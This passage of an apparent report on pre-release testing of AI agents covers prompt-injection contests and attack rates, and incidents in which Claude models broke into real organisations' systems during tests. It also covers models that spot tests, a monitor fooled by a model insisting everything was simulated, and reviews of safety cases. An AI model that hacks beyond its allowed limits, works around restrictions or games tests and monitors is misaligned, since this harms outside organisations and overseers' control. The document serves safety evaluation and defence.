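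The researchers later replayed a selection of the successful attacks. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. Because the replayed attacks had already succeeded once, these figures apply to an attacker who has a good collection of working attacks rather than to a beginner.

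Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. At that time, a retailer could not count on upgrading to a more powerful model to solve the problem.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the follow-up, a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool that covered only indirect attacks. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

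The rules let attackers see the conversation so far and know exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real fraudster would have to guess how the retailer's agent works. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. An attacker who builds up a false story over several emails might do better, but the contest did not test this.

In another respect, the headline rates understate the risk to a business. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Concealment makes an attack harder to catch, but the retailer loses the $100 even if the agent doesn't hide what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate.

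Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the contest, in 13 of 37 scenarios. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so testers were evidently not running out of ways to beat it, though some later successes may have been variations on earlier ones.

Skill varied widely among participants. One developed a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that relies on two or three of its own engineers could easily lack anyone that skilled. A product developer has more reason than a retailer to pay for a public contest because it can spread the cost over many customers.

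Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, also transferred best, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks from the weak Qwen3 VL model worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests its agent only with attacks copied from weaker models will therefore overestimate how secure the agent is.

The results of the two contests don't show that agents became safer. The average success rate was 12.7% in the first and about 3.2% in the second, but the first figure is a share of user sessions and the second is a share of attempts. As a share of attempts, the first contest's rate was about 3.4%, almost the same as the second's. Even these two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second contest had different scenarios and usually required the agent to hide what it had done.

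Replaying the same attacks on successive models gives somewhat better evidence. Dziemian and colleagues found that 45% of their selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The difference probably exaggerates the improvement, because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet had a chance to design any for Gemini 3 Pro.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and Claude and GPT models did best in the contest. Participants did not see the models' names, so favouritism in their attacks is unlikely.

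Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's model, also describes a new three-week contest that pays people to attack "production agent harnesses", the scaffolds of agents in real use. The new contest's results should be more useful to buyers, because a scaffold can make the same model much easier or harder to attack.

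### Attack rates in developers' system cards

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent was an early example of a developer reporting on an agent as well as its model. OpenAI launched the agent with ChatGPT's memory feature switched off to limit what an attacker could steal through hidden instructions. Like the retailer's rule about cards, this protection holds even when an attack gets through.

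In February 2026 Anthropic gave much more detail for Claude Opus 4.6, with separate rates for different settings, numbers of attempts and safeguards. The attack often worked when the model operated a graphical interface, but VentureBeat reports that it failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

Anthropic's results improved sharply within months. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its figures for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following success rates:

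| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

The table provides some of the best evidence that security does not always lag behind capability. The computer-use rate fell by a factor of about 40 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Safeguards outside the model also cut the browser rate for Opus 4.6 by more than 90%.

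The zero result warrants the same caution as a clean run of refund emails. The browser figures are consistent with 148 test cases. If those tests were independent, zero successes would put an upper bound of about 2% on the attack success rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases were not a random sample of future attacks.

Progress since then has been less even. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 did better than one of these older models and worse than the other. On Gray Swan's outside benchmark, however, it had the best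 result yet.

The success rate of attacks on coding agents rose from 0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8. A change in the attacks could explain this as well as a decline in the models' resistance could. A developer that keeps improving its attacks may report a rising rate even as its models get better at resisting them, which gives it an incentive to leave old tests unchanged.

OpenAI's figures raise the same difficulty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the indirect results for the next generation as the share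 of attacks that failed. Converted to success rates and set beside the GPT-5.6 figures, they are:

| Model | GPT-5.6 version | GPT-6 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 2.87% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 4.20% |

Sol seems to have improved, and Luna seems to have got worse. But if OpenAI used a harder test for GPT-6, Luna may not have got worse, and Sol may have improved more than the table suggests. OpenAI reports that the larger GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

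The same October results include a test, with no attacker, of whether a model respects a warning or works around it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Sol got around the restriction in 28% of cases, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 15.9%, down from 27%. OpenAI ran this test without the controls that would normally surround the model. The results are a good argument for those controls, because a retailer that only tells its agent not to spend more than $100 is relying on the model to follow the same kind of restriction.

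OpenAI also tries to make its tests resemble real work. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra's work raised about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A retailer can run a similar, smaller test by giving a new version of its agent last month's emails and comparing its refunds with those staff approved.

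### Faults outside the main model

Testing only the main model can miss failures elsewhere in a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes extra safeguards that keep the model from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. paddo explains that these safeguards can pass a request to a fallback model. Every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback. A customer who looked only at the main model's resistance to attacks would have misjudged how the product behaves, and the same could happen with any platform that switches between models to save money.

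Testers can also miss an attack. Although Anthropic published a 319-page system card when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, a jailbreak soon led the US government to impose export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This result gives some assurance against that technique but much less against new ones.

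Both companies now have newer models, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). None of the attack rates above covers these models.

### A proposal to simulate and certify agents

Most of the retailer's planning is manual, and a bank with hundreds of rules to follow would have far more to do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes automating much of this work and issuing a certificate at the end.

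The method starts with an "operational envelope", which sets out what an agent may do, the subjects it may handle, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and how much it may do without approval. A language model then writes test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measurements. For each regulation, it writes at least one scenario where the agent should apply the regulation and one where the agent should spot a breach. If a rule has a threshold, such as a duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, the tests include values just above and below it.

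Another language model grades the results. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a senior person's permission, and a lower score blocks the release. The certificate applies to one combination of code, model and ontology, so changing any of them cancels it. That last rule is good, and a buyer could adopt it without the rest of the system.

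Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that used a simulation to test an agent for screening new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulation exposed the error before the agent went live. A general test of the underlying model would probably not have found it, since the fault was in the bank's own setup.

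The experiment compared four ways of getting a language model to write the tests. Each method produced 450 scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology. The researchers checked them against 125 legal requirements and 25 faults they had planted in agents.

| What the test-writing model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
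| A set of invented users and situations | 33% | 53% |
| Loose extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full ontology | 48% | 40% |

The full ontology had clearly better coverage than the invented users, including when two other models wrote the tests. Its lead over the other two methods was too small to rule out chance. It also caught the fewest planted faults, though the differences in fault detection were not significant, and it did better on this measure with the other two models. For now, a company could get much of the benefit by giving a model the relevant regulations and asking it for test cases.

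None of the four methods is good enough to support the proposed certificate. Tuan and Sanyal want tests to cover 95% of the applicable rules, and their best method covered about half that. The full version might do better, because they withheld 30% of the regulatory rules from the ontology as a check on the experiment. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and the researchers have not compared either pass mark with rates of real incidents. The system that would block a release is still only a design.

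The pass mark is also a poor safety standard. Each set of tests in the pilot had 30 scenarios, so an agent could fail one and still pass with 97%. With one failure in 30, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15% (the 95% upper bound), and that one failure might be paying a fraudster. A better standard would require no forbidden outcomes and apply the percentage only to lesser mistakes.

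Tuan founded the company that develops the platform behind the proposal, and helped create the ontology and the checklist used to measure the ontology's coverage. The same Claude model wrote many of the tests and marked them all. The paper discloses all this and reports the unfavourable results, which makes it more credible, but a buyer should wait for someone else to repeat the experiment.

### Cost, and whether testing prevents incidents

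Public contests find faults cheaply. Prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack in the 2025 contest and less than $5 in the follow-up. Finding a new kind of weakness cost much more, because these figures exclude staff, computing and the contest platform, and many of the attacks were variations on each other. The figures also exclude repairs, which may well be the most expensive part.

A retailer's testing costs depend mainly on how low a failure rate it wants to demonstrate. If a person needs two minutes to check each email, 300 emails take ten hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Software that compares the payment log with the refund policy can do most of the checking, leaving staff to review payments that don't appear to follow the policy.

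It is much harder to say how many incidents red-teaming prevents. According to developers' figures, training and safeguards can reduce the success rate of known attacks, sometimes dramatically. But a lower success rate in tests does not necessarily mean fewer losses, and about half of the companies in VentureBeat's surveys had seen a product pass internal tests and then fail a customer. Outsiders found the Copilot flaws after Microsoft had released the product.

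Individual cases suggest that a well-chosen test could have helped. For example, PocketOS could have given its coding agent a faulty credential in an isolated copy, left a second token in another file, and checked whether the agent used that token. This test is easy to propose in hindsight, but a tester in March would not have known which token mattered and would have had hundreds of other things to try.

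Comparing companies that do and don't red-team would be misleading, because those with the most dangerous uses probably test the most. A product developer could run a fairer study by offering a full red-teaming exercise to a random half of its customers and counting incidents in both halves for a year. If 8% of untested deployments had an incident, as in McKinsey's survey, and testing halved that rate, the study would need about 550 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few vendors of AI agents have that many customers willing to take part, and even fewer would want to publish the result.

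## What tests before release miss and what outside reviewers add

In the first seven months of 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic meant to measure how well they could hack simulated targets, and had found no sign in its other pre-release checks that the models might attack real ones. A developer can run every kind of test described so far and still miss a dangerous behaviour if no test creates the conditions for it.

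### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. All four occurred during tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

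| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | The most serious case; the model ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
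| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | The model misread the evidence, but stopped once it concluded that the systems were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth, but apparently no worse than the others |

Anthropic's milder first account, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

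Anthropic now attributes the break-ins partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. The company also regrets making strong claims in July about what the models believed, based only on what the models had written. The same caution applies to Crane's "confession" from the PocketOS agent, since it is also only what a model wrote.

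Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable for hacking, but an agent doing office work can also mistake a real system for a test. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test copy.

Other developers have had similar trouble. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Meta and Google confirmed to the press in August and September that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. One careless contractor therefore can't explain the whole problem.

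### How to contain a test

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Testers could find an open connection before the model does by trying to get out of the environment themselves.

None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, so Opus 4.7 had no list to check its target against. A retailer that tests a refund agent should name the permitted systems in the instructions and block the rest on the network. The invented customers in the test should have email addresses on a domain the retailer owns, in case a message gets out. The Opus 4.6 case is a reason to give the agent a simple way to stop and report that a task is impossible. Someone should also watch the test, since each of Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

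Preparing for a visit from METR helped Anthropic find a break-in that its own search had missed. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of test runs, and found three incidents. Staff found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, after gathering more transcripts to share with METR, which had not yet investigated anything. A later search covered 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

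### The missing scenario

Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed realistic and artificial clues and had no solution within its permitted limits. When it later simulated one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, three independent runs would have a 99% chance of exposing the behaviour (1 − 0.2³). Anthropic needed this kind of test, because even thousands more runs of the existing ones could have missed the problem.

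Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. That is a clear improvement in the simulation, but still worrying. Anthropic has added the scenario to its pre-release tests and expects other gaps remain.

### When a model recognises a test

The newer models' lower rate may not carry over to real systems. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they concluded that the target was real.

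The UK's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions online. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether they were better trained or had noticed the test. The International AI Safety Report had already warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use.

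A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then:

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × r

Here *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, and *r* is its failure rate when it treats a situation as real. If testers observe failures in 2% of runs, *r* is 5% if the model recognises 60% of tests and 20% if it recognises 90%. Testers rarely know *a*, so they usually can't tell from the test score which rate is correct.

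A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may act more recklessly when the scenario appears to have no real consequences. A retailer can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting the agent handle real emails, which contain no artificial clues that it is being tested, while staff approve every refund.

### Changes after the test

The agent the retailer is using six months after testing may differ from the one it tested. Model updates are the obvious cause, but an agent with a memory can also change through ordinary use. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how an agent can store misleading material from one conversation and later treat it as established knowledge. For example, a customer might tell the refund agent that a manager has waived the photo requirement for damaged goods. If the agent saves this as a note,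 it may apply the waiver to that customer's later claims.

Kasneci and Kasneci base their framework on other people's research and don't estimate how often this happens. Their recommendation to test whole sequences of interactions is still sensible, because a fraudster can spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. The retailer should run some tests over many sessions with the agent's memory switched on, and staff should be able to read and delete what the agent has stored.

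Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked 11-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers. A safeguard's test results don't apply to any period when it wasn't running. To catch such gaps, a retailer could send its live agent a bad request every morning, such as a refund claim for an invented order, and raise an alarm if the request gets through.

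### Tests that are too easy or too short

Some models are too capable for the available tests to measure their limits. For its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, which would matter more to a retailer than its success on the hardest problems.

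Long tasks are especially hard to test before release, because an evaluator needs results in days while a customer may leave an agent running for months. Anthropic describes designing tests that represent real use as an open research problem. This is easier for a company with a narrow use for an agent. A retailer can test its agent on a random sample of last year's emails, whereas Anthropic has to anticipate everything its customers might ask.

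### Safe agents in unsafe teams

Testing each agent separately may not be enough if several work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. The teams behaved less safely, and the gap did not clearly shrink or grow in more capable models. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a buyer can't assume a more capable model will solve the problem.

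Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens in human offices. Agents in teams were less likely to check for problems that affected the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's. Suppose a single refund agent checks the customer's identity in 95% of cases, while each agent in a team of three that splits up the work checks it in only 60%. If the three act independently, they will all skip the check in 6.4% of cases (0.4³), slightly more than the single agent's 5%.

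Srinivasan and Matthews found two remedies that reliably made a group of agents behave as a single agent would: making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having a coordinating agent publish a document with the safety requirements. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise each other's work did not reliably do this. A company could easily try both of the remedies that worked. They might not prevent the spread of cheating that Vaid found in larger networks, so the company should test for that as well.

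### How to build a safety case

A list of test results leaves the reader to work out what they prove. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a defined setting. One common format divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A small retailer with about 100 refund requests a day might write the following:

| Part | Content |
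|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's wrongful refunds will cost at most $5,000 a month |
| Argument | Ordinary mistakes will cost at most $3,000, and a burst of fraud at most $2,000 |
| Evidence on mistakes | The agent made no wrong refunds in 300 randomly chosen past requests, so its error rate is probably at most 1%; that means about 30 errors a month, each capped at $100 |
| Evidence on fraud | In trials, the payment service shut the agent off after 20 refunds in an hour |
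| Conditions | The case expires after three months, or as soon as the model, tools or limits change |

A reviewer then looks for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. A serious one here is that a group of fraudsters could make two false claims an hour about real orders without triggering the shut-off. If every claim succeeded, they would take up to $4,800 in a day (48 × $100), almost the whole month's allowance. The retailer would have to add another control, such as a daily comparison of refunds with returned goods, or argue for a weaker claim. More tests of the agent would not have revealed this flaw, because it is in the argument.

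### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to overlook reasons it might be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what outside reviewers can find. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to do this. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one.

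Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests, but they did not accept that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A single change can get past ordinary controls and cause serious damage without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million.

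The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two because Knight Capital's losses did not reach the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. DeepMind might object that both incidents were accidents, while its safety case concerned deliberate harm. But if one careless change can do so much damage, deliberate harm by a model might not need much stealth either.

Many of the reviewers' other questions were about the setting. They could not tell whether the safety case covered Gemini alone or also its scaffold and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a research group or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release or had written it purely as research.

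The reviewers could not answer these questions from evaluation scores alone. They recommend that developers also provide the records that other safety-critical industries keep, such as those showing how engineers identified hazards, estimated risks and set safety requirements. The organisation also needs scrutiny, because staff who rely too heavily on AI may gradually stop catching its mistakes. For example, a retailer has this problem if its employees approve every refund without reviewing it, even if its agent did well in tests.

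The review took about four person-months of work. That is too much for a small retailer but manageable for a product developer with many customers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also makes a structured argument. Eight claims support its assessment of the risk from misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Others concern how well Anthropic has trained its models and how likely its safeguards are to prevent harm. Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

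METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October. The reviewers agreed on balance that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

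This agrees with the conclusion but not with much of the argument. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also won't last long, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable. METR had difficulty finding an upper limit for Mythos 5, which suggests that even the claim about limited capabilities will become harder to check.

METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly in its sabotage risk report on Claude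 Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

### Access, independence and the power to delay

Outside reviewers have gained much more access in a short time. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

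A developer's right to redact can greatly limit the evidence an outside review presents. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster.

| Review | What the reviewers could examine | Developer's control over publication |
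|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case, April 2026 | Public documents, with one clarification from DeepMind | Could comment on a draft |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

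In these cases, the reviewers with the most access could publish the least of the evidence they relied on. The public therefore has to choose between mostly trusting those reviewers' judgement and relying on a less-informed argument that it can check.

The reviews also came too late to delay anything. METR's October and November reviews assessed models that Anthropic already had in July, and the DeepMind review appeared long after Gemini 2.5 Pro went on sale. An earlier review could influence the release decision, but only if the developer is willing to wait for it and act on it.

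*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would often have to withdraw from an audit.

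The point about authority is hard to dispute, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The point about independence is fair in principle, but METR has repeatedly published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Social ties might still soften a judgement in ways outsiders would never see. Using several evaluators would help, and Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR has tried a broader approach too. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

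### Are developers ready for audits?

Amodei wants every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs precise claims to check, and Cotra finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to confirm or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

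Cotra works at METR, which would carry out some of those investigations, but publishing the evidence would also expose METR's mistakes. The proposal would require developers to reveal methods they now treat as trade secrets. Still, the November redactions show how little an outsider can check without that evidence.

The objection to audits applies much less to a refund agent. "The agent never sends a refund to a card other than the one used for the order" is a precise claim, and an auditor could check it in an afternoon with a test account and the payment log. Business buyers can therefore ask for audits of ordinary products before a science of catastrophic risk exists.

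### Staged release and monitoring

No test or review will catch everything, so a company also needs to limit the damage from whatever they miss. One way is to release an agent in stages. For example, a large retailer might receive 10,000 emails a day, cap refunds at $100 and use an agent that makes a wrongful refund in 1% of cases without anyone knowing. A full release could cost up to $10,000 a day, while limiting the agent to 5% of the emails would reduce the maximum to about $500.

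If staff check 100 of the agent's decisions at random each day, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error within three days. By then the small release would have cost up to $1,500, compared with $30,000 for the full one. But staff must keep handling the other emails for a while. A staged release also protects less against fraud, because criminals may not notice the agent until it handles every email. The retailer should therefore keep its limits on refunds after the last stage.

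The agent's freedom can also depend on the action. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, requiring a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones through a separate channel. The refund agent might pay a $20 refund by itself, ask an employee to confirm an $80 one, and refer a $500 one to a manager who checks the order independently.

Monitoring continues the testing after release, and how well it works depends on its design. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of its break-ins. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The safeguards it sells with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because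 the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor treated everything as simulated too.

A retailer's monitor should therefore judge the agent by its payments, as in red-teaming, and ignore its explanations. The retailer can also use the results to check its safety case. The small retailer's case allows for about one wrong refund a day, so if staff find 15 in a week, the retailer should go back to requiring human approval for every refund until it knows why.

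## Certification, insurance and law as incentives to test

Most of the tests and reviews described so far are voluntary, and a company that pays for them may get little in return. A certificate that buyers trust, a lower insurance premium or the threat of a fine could change that. At the end of 2026 these incentives are still weak for ordinary business agents. The most common certificates don't cover how an agent behaves, insurers have little data on losses, and the European Union has postponed its main testing duties until December 2027.

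### What three certificates examine

A retailer choosing an AI agent to handle refunds may see SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 listed on vendors' websites, but assessors do quite different work for each.

A SOC 2 Type I report covers whether a company's data controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might check that the company closes former employees' accounts promptly.

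ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. Before certifying a company, an assessor reads documents and interviews staff to check whether the company has made someone responsible for AI, assesses the risks of its systems and corrects the problems it finds. A vendor may have to show that it has a process for testing its agent, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate. In principle, a vendor could follow its process, find that 20% of attacks succeed, record a manager's decision to accept the risk, and keep its certificate.

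AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists its six areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Assessors audit the company and also test the agent by attacking it. However, documents alone can satisfy some of the safety requirements, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British standards body's own role as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

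| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Controls over systems and data | Management of AI across a company | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Does the assessor check documents? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the assessor check management processes? | Partly | Yes, mainly | Yes |
| Does the assessor test the agent's behaviour? | No | No | Yes, with simulated attacks |
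| Renewal | Usually a new report each year | Every three years, with yearly checks | Yearly audit, with new tests each quarter |

### How much an AIUC-1 certificate proves

Accounts vary on how many simulated attacks the testing includes. According to an unsigned article by AgentCertified, AIUC requires at least 5,000 before it will insure an agent, covering prompt injection, jailbreaks and data theft. UiPath, which sells office automation software, mentioned more than 2,000 risk scenarios when it announced its certificate. The figures may count different things, since testers can run one scenario several times.

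If an agent survived 5,000 independent attacks, its true failure rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below about 0.06% (3 / 5,000). If the 5,000 were variations on 50 ideas, the evidence would be closer to that from 50 independent attacks, and the upper bound would be about 6%. A buyer should therefore ask how many distinct attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded. The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from the firm Schellman, describes the result as pass or fail, which is less useful to a buyer than a rate.

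AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the tests can cover new kinds of attack. But a vendor that changes its model the day after a quarterly test could sell the changed agent for three months before anyone tests it again. If changes happen at random times, the average wait for the next test is about six weeks. The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal proposed would lapse as soon as the model changed. The buyer also needs to know which model version, tools and data the assessment covered.

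ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an online reference page, lists UiPath, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and Fin, a customer-service agent, among the certified. Fin does much the same work as the refund agent. ElevenLabs also contributed to the standard, which doesn't make its certificate worthless but does make the scheme less independent. arc42 likewise cautions that AIUC-1 is the commercial project of a single small company.

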